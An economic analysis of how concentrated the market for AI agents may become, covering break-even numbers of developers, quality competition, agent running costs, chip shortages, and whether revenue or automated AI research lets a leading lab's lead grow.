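However, training and inference compute can replace each other only within limits, typically over a few factors of ten. The calculation also ignores prices, which would probably fall if one developer quadrupled its output. On any particular task, more training presumably stops helping at some point. On long tasks, though, the advantage of size may be larger than the example suggests. Fogelson and colleagues reported diminishing returns, so inference compute is probably a poor substitute for training on these tasks, which would make c greater than 1.

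### How many developers break even

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI agents. All developers have the same running costs, and each must also spend a certain sum on training every year.

If developers sell identical agents and each can serve any number of customers, buyers choose the cheapest. Developers then undercut each other until the price equals the running cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. That price leaves nothing to pay for training, so two developers would both lose money even if training were cheap, and the market can support only one.

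Competition is milder when developers have limited capacity, because a developer that can't serve more customers gains nothing by undercutting. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that firms that build capacity first and set prices afterwards can end up with the same result as if they had competed on quantity. With N equal developers, each then gets 1/N of total spending S and keeps 1/N of that after running costs. That leaves it S/N² to pay the training cost F, so the number that can break even is

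N = √(S / F), rounded down

Now suppose that the agents differ enough for each developer to keep 40% of its revenue after running costs, however many rivals it has. Anthropic projected about that margin for 2025. Each developer then has 0.4 · S/N to spend on training, so 0.4 · S/F developers can break even.

| Yearly training cost per developer | Identical, unlimited capacity | Identical, limited capacity | Differentiated |
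|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| $8 billion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| $16 billion | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| $32 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A distinct product helps a great deal while training is cheap. If the market stays the same size, it no longer helps any firm survive after the training cost has doubled three times. If customers' spending doubled each time as well, the market would stay as it is in the first row.

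Korinek and Vipra argue that as training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, but more capable models also enlarge the market, and it is unclear whether costs or the market will grow faster. They cite research estimating that compute spending on frontier systems was roughly tripling each year. Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI's revenue was also tripling each year. If both rates held for the whole industry, the number of developers that could break even would stay the same.

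Korinek and Vipra add that one general model can serve many industries, so a developer can spread its fixed cost over uses such as copyediting, travel planning and medical advice. They compare the market to the early years of online platforms, when many firms lost money for years before a shake-out left only one or a few.

The market Korinek and Vipra observed was nevertheless fiercely competitive. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had taken third place within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered running costs, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition.

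In the table, the market has room for the fewest developers when price competition is harshest, so this price war is not evidence against concentration. If all the developers survive it, someone must be covering their losses, which investors have so far been willing to do.

### When developers choose how much to spend

In the example, every developer faces a given training cost. Real developers choose how much to spend, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. This is the central idea of the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If the only fixed cost is a flour mill of a certain size, a larger market has room for more mills. But if firms can use advertising or research to make customers willing to pay more, a larger market increases the return on that spending. Firms then spend more, and the number of firms may not increase.

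Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost. It is sunk because a firm can't get the money back when it leaves the market, and endogenous because firms decide how much to spend. He compared 20 food and drink industries across six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated in industries where firms advertised little, but even the largest markets remained concentrated where firms advertised heavily.

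A simple version of his theory shows what determines the number of firms. Suppose that developers compete on quantity as before, and that customers will pay twice as much for an agent of twice the quality. To raise quality by 1%, a developer has to raise its fixed spending F by β%. Each developer increases its spending until the last dollar brings in only a dollar, which gives

β · F = 2 · S · (N − 1)² / N³

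New developers enter until the profits are gone, so F = S/N². Substituting this into the first equation gives

(N − 1)² / N = β / 2

Market size S cancels out, so the number of developers depends only on β, which measures how hard it is to raise quality by spending more. If the market grows tenfold, each developer spends ten times as much and their number stays the same.

For agents, the earlier estimates of horizon elasticity give rough values of β. If quality means task horizon and most fixed spending goes to compute, β is one divided by the elasticity, or 2.2 for an elasticity of 0.454. The numbers of developers in the table are rounded down.

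| Assumption about quality | Gain from 1% more spending | Developers that break even |
|---|---|---|
| Rises more than in proportion to spending | Over 1% | 1 |
| Proportional to horizon, all algorithms secret | 0.89% | 2 |
| Proportional to horizon, algorithms shared | 0.454% | 2 |
| Proportional to horizon, loss scaling law | 0.155% | 5 |
| Rises like the value of Claude Code sessions | 0.077% | 8 |

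(The last row multiplies the elasticity of 0.454 by 0.17, the rough estimate of how session value responded to longer horizons.)

For there to be a single winner, therefore, 1% more spending has to raise what customers will pay by more than 1%. If horizons grew exponentially with compute and customers paid in proportion to them, this condition would eventually hold, because each further 1% of compute would lengthen horizons by a larger percentage. Under the measured power laws it does not hold, even if customers pay in full for every extra hour of horizon. Contests between customers, such as lawsuits, are the likely exception.

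The exact numbers of developers are unreliable because they depend on the elasticities, which are uncertain. The calculation also assumes that developers are equally good at turning money into quality and that none has a head start.

### Survivors of unequal quality

Followers can survive without matching the leader. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed why in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) and *Natural Oligopolies* (1983). In their theory, all buyers agree on which product is best, but some care more about quality than others.

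In a common textbook version, a buyer who pays p for an agent of quality s gains θ · s − p, where θ measures how much that buyer cares. The values of θ are spread evenly between a and b, and each buyer chooses one of two agents with the same running cost. If the leader's quality is s₂ and the follower's is s₁, the developers' best markups over running cost are

leader: (s₂ − s₁) · (2b − a) / 3

follower: (s₂ − s₁) · (b − 2a) / 3

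If b is less than 2a, the follower's markup would have to be negative. Buyers are then so alike that the leader can profitably serve all of them, and the follower sells nothing. The market is winner-take-all even if the leader is only slightly ahead.

If buyers differ more in how much they care about quality, the follower sells to those who care least. Suppose the buyer who cares most cares ten times as much as the one who cares least. The leader then gets 70% of the customers, at 2.4 times the follower's markup, and makes 85% of the two firms' combined earnings above running costs. The follower can stay in the market if the remaining 15% covers its fixed cost, which may be much lower than the leader's.

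Both markups are proportional to the gap in quality. A follower that caught up completely would start a price war that wiped out both firms' profits, so it may do better to stay a little behind and charge less.

The same theory limits how many developers can coexist. Any developer except the one at the bottom gains by cutting its price until its keenest customer cares at least twice as much as its least keen. The number of developers must therefore satisfy

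N < 1 + log₂(b / a)

If the buyers who care most about quality value it ten times as much as those who care least, at most four firms can sell anything, however large the market. If they value it a hundred times as much, at most seven can. Buyers of AI seem to vary a lot, from hobbyists to businesses with critical tasks, so under this theory a few firms are more likely to survive than only one.

Shaked and Sutton's limit applies when better quality mainly raises the fixed cost. The number of developers stays small if all buyers would choose the best agent when every agent is sold at its running cost. But if the best agent is so expensive to run that some buyers would still prefer a cheaper one at those prices, there is room for more developers, and their number may grow with the market.

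### What an agent costs per hour

The cost of running agents on long tasks therefore matters for market structure. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord estimated this cost from a METR chart of how each agent's task horizon increases with the money spent per task. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage.

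Spending more on an agent lengthens its horizon quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally hardly at all. Each agent therefore has a point at which it most cheaply does work that would take a human an hour. Ord put this lowest price at 40 cents for xAI's Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The agents cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to level off, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

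These prices exclude failed attempts. GPT-5 needs two attempts on average to complete a two-hour task. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the task costs $480 on average, while an engineer would charge $240.

On the chart, agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending on inference explains part of METR's trend. If so, the economic use of agents will fall further and further behind the headline horizons. He warns that the chart contains few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's models may have been estimates, possibly several times too high.

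Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied to this analysis and to a related one by Ord on reinforcement learning. It agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, and that a developer can't spread this cost over its customers as it can with training. But Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year. It adds that small models trained to imitate large ones often do better on benchmarks than in practice, so the true rate may be lower.

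A commenter in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* also questions whether hourly cost is the right test, doubting that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. If long tasks are worth more per hour, customers may accept a higher hourly price for them. The Claude Code data in the previous section suggest the opposite, but they cover few of the longest tasks.

Ord and Epoch AI measure different things, and both can be right. The longest tasks are expensive when only the leader's agent can do them, and become much cheaper once followers catch up. At Epoch AI's rate, a capability that costs $350 an hour would cost between $110 and $160 six months later. The leader therefore has no competitors when its product is hardest to sell. Customers who would otherwise hire an engineer at $120 an hour have good reason to wait, while those whose work no engineer could do in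 time, or at all, have more reason to pay.

### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a finished task

Developers charge business customers by the token, and studies disagree about how fast these prices are falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, finds that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The yearly drop is almost 32-fold for high-performing models and 1.7-fold for the weakest. It also attributes a significant part of the progress on some benchmarks to the use of more expensive models.

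Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much slower decline, about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant capability. *The Price of Progress* tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, while Zhu's index reflects prices across the whole market. Both estimates can be right if a few cheap models improve quickly and most sellers barely change their prices.

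Zhu's index fell because new models were better, while the average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly. New models typically cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. This makes it harder for a leader to earn more per token by releasing a better model. It has to sell more tokens instead, or hope that its customers' tasks use more of them.

Coding agents use many more tokens than chat or simpler code questions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares the three and finds that agents cost far more because they feed the same material into the model again and again as they work. Their token use also varied widely between problems, and even between runs on the same problem. A lower token price therefore doesn't guarantee a cheaper finished task.

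It is still unclear whether finished tasks are getting cheaper across the market. Zhu tried to measure this but could not tell whether the cost was rising or falling, because the data on how many tokens each model uses came from a single measurement in summer 2026. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, whose work Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest combination of model and settings, so a customer who stays with the newest model won't save as much.

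Current prices may also be too low to last. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) attributes part of the decline in prices to developers with spare capacity selling below running cost to win customers. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that these subsidies will end as OpenAI and Anthropic go public, because shareholders will want profits. If prices rise because weaker rivals have closed, that would support the winner-take-all argument. A chip shortage could also raise prices, but it would affect competition differently.

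### When the leader runs out of chips

A software company can usually sell another copy of its product at almost no cost, but a developer of AI agents needs chips to serve each customer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much work the world's chips can do. It models Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, as all running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

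| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Total output of the chips, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The longer an agent works, the more of its own earlier output it has to read, so long tasks belong in the lower rows. Longer task horizons therefore make the shortage worse, because the same chips produce one-fortieth as many tokens in the last row as in the first.

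Epoch AI estimated demand by extrapolating from reported usage at Apple and Meta to all software engineers who use AI daily, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Total token use was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. If supply and demand were equal today, then at unchanged prices supply would cover about a third of demand after one year and a ninth after two. Epoch AI stresses how uncertain this is, because it doesn't know which models produced the tokens and because smaller models increasingly do work that used to require large ones. Supply already showed signs of strain by May 2026, when Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas at peak hours.

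A chip shortage limits how much of the market a leader can take. A leader with 30% of the chips that serve customers can handle only about 30% of the work if its agents need as much computing per task as its rivals' do. The remaining customers have to buy from rivals, even if they all prefer the leader's agent. Those rivals can then charge more than their running costs and use the difference to pay for some of their training. In the limited-capacity column of the earlier table, the market can support five developers instead of one at a training cost of $4 billion.

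The leader also needs chips to train its next model. In Epoch AI's formula for increasing returns, a developer with a fixed stock of chips produces the most when it uses a share c/(1 + c) of them for training, which is half when c is 1. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that about 40% of OpenAI's compute served customers. A leader can sell more this year by shifting chips from research to serving customers, but it risks having a weaker model next year.

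Limited capacity restricts the leader's share of the work much more than its share of the revenue. If the leader did 30% of the work and charged five times its rivals' price, it would collect 68% of the revenue. Epoch AI expects the market to divide roughly this way, with the customers who will pay most, such as programmers, using the largest models and everyday users moving to smaller ones.

The shortage may also ease. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, mostly in response to demand for AI. Until it eases, rivals benefit from scarcity only if they can get chips, and a leader that earns twice as much from each chip can afford to outbid them.

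## Whether a lead feeds on itself

A leader that outbids its rivals for chips can train a better model, win more customers with it and buy even more chips the next year. The model can also do part of the research on its successor. If either of these feedback loops is strong enough, a lead of a few months grows on its own. Otherwise, the lead fades once rivals spend as much.

### Revenue that buys compute

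A small model shows how strong the revenue loop has to be. It is a home-made illustration, not a published result. Two developers sell agents and spend all their revenue on compute:

horizon ∝ C^g

revenue ∝ horizon^s

next year's compute ∝ revenue

Here C is this year's compute, g is the horizon elasticity, and s is how strongly a developer's share of revenue responds to its horizon. If the leader has k times the follower's compute, its horizon is k^g times as long and its revenue is k^(g·s) times as large. Next year it therefore has k^(g·s) times the follower's compute. The lead grows only if

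g · s > 1

The table starts with a leader that has twice the follower's compute and uses the elasticity of 0.454 from the Llama and Qwen models.

| s | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| 2.2 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 5.8 times | 26 times |

(The developers in this example rent their chips by the year. If they kept old chips, the lead would change more slowly, but the threshold would be the same.)

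The threshold of 2.2 applies when both developers use the same algorithms. If each developer's compute also pays for experiments whose results it keeps secret, the elasticity rises to about 0.89 and the threshold falls to 1.13. That figure treats experiments as the only input to research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives them about two thirds of the weight. A leader with more compute but no more researchers than its rival then has an elasticity of

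0.454 × (1 + 0.95 × 0.33) ≈ 0.60

which puts the threshold at about 1.7. If the leader's revenue also pays for proportionally more researchers, the elasticity returns to 0.89.

The same threshold appears in a mathematical problem about an urn. The urn starts with a few red and blue balls, and someone adds one ball at a time. The chance that the next ball is red is proportional to the number of red balls raised to some power p, and likewise for blue. If p is below 1, the colours' shares even out, while if p is above 1, one colour eventually gets every new ball. If p is exactly 1, the case George Pólya studied, the shares settle at a level that depends on early luck. In the model of the two developers, the balls are units of compute and p is g · s.

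The economist W. Brian Arthur made this kind of process famous in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, each of two technologies becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so a run of early adopters can lock the market into one of them, even the worse one. The feedback between AI developers is less direct, because a customer gains little from other customers choosing the same agent unless the developer uses the revenue to build a better model.

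In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for a single firm's growth. They multiply how strongly revenue responds to capability by how strongly capability responds to compute and data. If the product exceeds 1, the firm's progress accelerates without outside help. But two developers in a fast-growing market could both meet that condition while the ratio between them stayed the same. One pulls away only if customers shift their spending towards it.

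### How closely revenue follows the better agent

The exponent s is easiest to read as a market share. The last column of the table shows the share of the two developers' combined revenue that a leader with twice its rival's horizon must win for its lead to grow.

| Assumption | g | s must exceed | Share of revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared algorithms | 0.454 | 2.2 | 82% |
| Secret algorithms, equal research staffs | 0.60 | 1.7 | 76% |
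| Secret algorithms, staff grows with compute | 0.89 | 1.13 | 69% |
| Same as above, with a higher basic elasticity | 1.42 | 0.70 | 62% |

The last row uses an elasticity of 0.73, which the recent four-month doubling time may imply. If that figure is right and the leader keeps its secrets, it needs only a modest response from customers for its lead to feed on itself.

The earlier estimate from Claude Code, that the value of a session rises by about 0.17% when horizons grow by 1%, doesn't measure s, which describes how customers divide their spending between the agents on sale. If everyone buys the best agent, s is very large even when that agent is only slightly more useful than the others.

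There is little direct evidence on switching. Fortune (2025) cites Not Diamond, a startup that sells software for choosing between models, as saying that 85% of companies that use AI use more than one model. Such companies can move work to a better agent quickly, which suggests a high s. But they may use several models because each is good at different tasks, in which case a longer horizon on software tasks won't bring in all their spending. The figure doesn't show how they divide that spending, and Not Diamond has a commercial interest in it being high.

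What happened in 2025 also fits the model poorly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had significantly less compute than OpenAI at the end of that year, yet Anthropic's revenue had just grown ninefold (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). A developer's revenue evidently depends on what it chooses to build and for whom, as well as on the size of its training runs.

Shaked and Sutton's theory of quality competition suggests that extending a lead might not increase the leader's share of earnings. In the earlier example, the leader makes 85% of the two firms' earnings above running costs whether it is slightly or far ahead, so a follower would gain a great deal by overtaking it. If both developers reinvested those earnings, the leader would have between five and six times the follower's compute every year. At the rates used earlier for a follower with a tenth of the compute,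 the follower would stay roughly five to seven months behind.

### Money that arrives before revenue

Developers don't live on revenue alone. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations pay for most of what AI companies spend. Suppose a share φ of each developer's budget comes from outsiders who ignore small differences in horizon. A small lead then grows only if

g · s · (1 − φ) > 1

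When half the money comes from outside, the thresholds for s double, from 2.2 to 4.4 with shared algorithms and from 1.13 to about 2.3 with secret ones.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised money far ahead of its sales. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the buildout. Lenders committed much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

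About $34.5 billion of the debt is for systems built on Google's AI chips. A company created for this one deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the equipment can be sold, and the chip company Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google will cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

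The interest rates put an upper limit on what these guarantees are worth. Lenders charged 5.75% on $24 billion that Broadcom guarantees and 8.5% on $4.5 billion that it doesn't. On the $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year. The guarantees may be worth less, because the lenders who have them also get repaid first. Even without a guarantee, investors were willing to lend billions against Anthropic's future payments.

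Google trains its own frontier models, but it is guaranteeing a direct competitor's rent because it also sells chips. A chip supplier has good reason to keep several developers in business, since a single surviving developer would probably bargain much harder over prices. The suppliers' interests therefore work against the revenue loop.

Still, Anthropic has to make its lease payments for five years whether or not customers come. Debt lets a follower spend more than its current revenue allows, but the follower still needs revenue to repay it. Anthropic's sales then grew enormously, and nobody has yet seen what happens to a borrower whose sales disappoint. The leader can also borrow. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028, for customers including OpenAI. If investors came to expect a single winner, they would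 lend mainly to the leading developer, and outside money would then strengthen the loop.

Shareholders and parent companies can wait longer than lenders. Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling shares in May (Anthropic, 2026). Google, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists as controlling the most AI computing power, can pay for its models out of advertising profits. A government could support a national developer for security reasons, even with no commercial return. But money doesn't guarantee a good model. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend the billions a leading model costs, and three of them have had little success to show for it.

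### When AI does the research

The research loop could work much faster, because better software makes existing chips more productive. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines a scenario in which AI can do all the work of AI researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects that number to reach many millions within a few years. It guesses that this extra labour might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two.

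Whether progress then speeds up further depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In Forethought's simplest example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months for it, and the doubling after that takes four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

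Forethought summarizes this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress slows if r is below 1, and if r is above 1 it accelerates until it approaches some physical limit.

This strongly affects the gap between two developers. Suppose a follower fully automates its research 180 days after the leader, and each developer's first doubling takes 30 days. Suppose also that they have equal computing power and share nothing.

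| r | First three doublings | Leader's software advantage when the follower automates | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41 and 55 days | 14 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 30, 30 and 30 days | 64 times | 64 times |
| 1.4 | 30, 25 and 20 days | No limit in the model | No limit in the model |

With an r of 0.7, the leader pulls far ahead and then loses most of its advantage, because the follower makes the easy discoveries while the leader works on the hard ones. With an r of 1.4, the doubling time falls to zero after about 167 days, before the follower has started. In reality some limit would stop the leader before that point, and the follower could then catch up. If better software lengthens horizons as much as extra compute does, a 14-fold advantage makes the leader's horizon a little over three times as long as the follower's, and a 1.8-fold advantage makes it 1.3 times as long.

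Forethought argues that r is probably above 1. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These studies mostly measure effort by counting researchers, who may not have been the main cause of progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the corresponding number at about 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

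In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter period. If that happened inside one company, rivals a few months behind would suddenly be years behind, measured at their old pace, until they automated their own research.

### What slows automated research

AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million additional AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. An attempt to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute was inconclusive. Forethought replies that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them.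 To the extent that experiments limit progress, the research loop depends on who can buy the most chips, and therefore on the revenue loop.

Training also takes time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback from AI to research by the rate at which further research becomes harder. If this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but they multiply by at most that ratio in each cycle, however fast the research goes. With a ratio of 1.5, a small gap could grow 2.25-fold in a year if cycles last six months, and about fivefold if they last three. A leader that shortens its development cycle can therefore gain more than one that hires additional researchers.

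The loop may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each originally uses half the compute, perfecting one makes the whole system at most twice as efficient. Progress speeds up, then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process. They expect the largest gains where results take little compute to check, as in making code run faster, and smaller gains where testing an idea means training a new model. After such a spurt, a leader could have cheaper models that are no better at the long, messy tasks customers want done.

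### How far automation has gone

The laboratories' own figures show that their work is changing rapidly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that by the second quarter of 2026 engineers were each merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.

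OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. At that rate, spending would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

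None of this measures how much faster the models improve. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and heavy spending on agents shows only that a company expects them to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate that research productivity must rise 15% with each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index for progress to accelerate on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Even if productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, which they think is very likely an overestimate, it rose only about 9% per point.

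An average over 16 points could hide a recent change, though. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, productivity rose by 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note on the paper, two of its authors, who work at METR, call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9% per point, the loop has about 0.6 times the strength it needs to sustain itself, so an initial 1% advantage in research adds another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. If secret research yielded 2.5 times as much as before, the elasticity of 0.89 in the revenue model would rise to about 1.5, and s would have to exceed only about 0.65. The two loops could then widen the gap together even if neither could sustain itself alone. This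 calculation uses the inflated productivity figure and lets the gains accumulate for years, so it is close to a best case for the leader.

METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9 times, which is smaller than the productivity claims suggest. Anthropic's own figure, from the system card of its model Haiku 5.5, was lower, according to Globaia, a website that summarizes METR's assessment. METR's figure was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models.

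A 1.9-fold speedup would still be enough to change the order of developers if only one achieved it. Each year, that developer would make as much progress as its rivals make in 1.9 years, so its lead would grow by almost 11 months. If all developers sped up equally, a six-month lead would shrink to about three months, because the follower would cover the same distance in about half the time.

### Who gets the faster research

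The leading developer gets the best research agent first and can use it in-house before selling it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large gaps in capability and power. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that the company considers its methods valuable to rivals.

A compute lead may also make new algorithms more useful to the leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for training on text improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. As an extreme case, they consider the formula

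capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose that both developers have algorithms of quality 100, but the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. The leader's capability is then 10,000 and the follower's is 100, so a tenfold compute lead becomes a hundredfold capability lead even though they share every algorithm. The same formula limits a leader that relies on research alone. With 100 units of compute, it can't get past 10,000 however good its algorithms become, and has to buy more chips to go further.

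Followers gain if improvements spread. Burtsev extends his model to several laboratories, each of which benefits from its own progress and from that of the others. For two identical laboratories, his equations imply that small gains grow across both when

own feedback + transfer > 1

but that the gap between the two laboratories grows only when

own feedback − transfer > 1

If own feedback is 0.7 and transfer is 0.4, their sum is 1.1 and their difference is 0.3. Both laboratories speed up, although neither could do so alone, and the gap between them closes. If own feedback is 1.2 and transfer is 0.1, both speed up and the gap widens. Burtsev's simulations show the same contrast: the gap between closed laboratories grows, while an open group with 20% less research effort gets from broadly competent AI to far stronger AI in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. He chose all of these inputs for illustration,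 and nobody has measured how much transfer occurs between real laboratories.

The leader controls some of that transfer. If it sells its best research agent, its rivals can use the agent to improve their own models. If it keeps the agent in-house, it gives up revenue that could have paid for chips, and customers who want such an agent will buy the best one available, possibly from a rival.

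## How followers stay competitive

A leader can refuse to sell its best research agent, but it can't control most of what helps its rivals. Chips get cheaper for everyone, researchers publish their methods or change employers, and competitors can use any model that customers can buy. These shorten a follower's lag only if they help the follower more than the leader, and several of them help the leader at least as much.

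### Cheaper training

In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of such savings. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both improvements lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). They also let a given sum buy better performance, so the biggest spender's performance rises too (the performance effect).

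In their illustration, a large company reaches a new capability first, a mid-sized firm reaches it later, and an individual later still. By then the company has something better. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. This makes it harder to charge a high price for last year's capability, but it doesn't threaten a leader that has moved on to a better one.

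Pilz and colleagues warn that the leader may keep its customers even when performance on a skill, such as reading handwritten digits, reaches its ceiling and followers catch up. Google, for example, built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A firm that has organized its work around such a product may keep using it even when a rival's model is just as good.

### How much of the progress is shared

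This analysis starts by assuming that every developer gets the same chips and algorithms at the same time, which is no longer realistic. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own AI chips, which their own teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much developers gain from methods that others lack. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute C and their scores y on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and fitted

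ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + 0.79 · log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress across the whole field, the developer term captures whatever one company does better in all its models, and the model term captures the remainder. Because tenfold compute adds 0.79 to the left side, an effect of size δ has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/0.79). For shared progress between the first and last periods, that factor is 7.5. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factor is about 3.4, close to the 3.5 that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from task horizons.

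At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90% of performance. The equation's performance measure rose by 2.5 between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer only 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, compared with OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did compared with Meta's.

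Secret methods matter more for smaller models. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. So a follower can be very good at building models that need little compute and still not threaten the leader at the frontier.

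The finding about the frontier is tentative. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues had to use one website's estimates of training compute. The developer effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so uncertain that they could be zero, so the data can't establish how much of an advantage the leading companies get from proprietary techniques. The study also leaves out reasoning models, where much of the recent progress has occurred.

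### Algorithms that help large developers more

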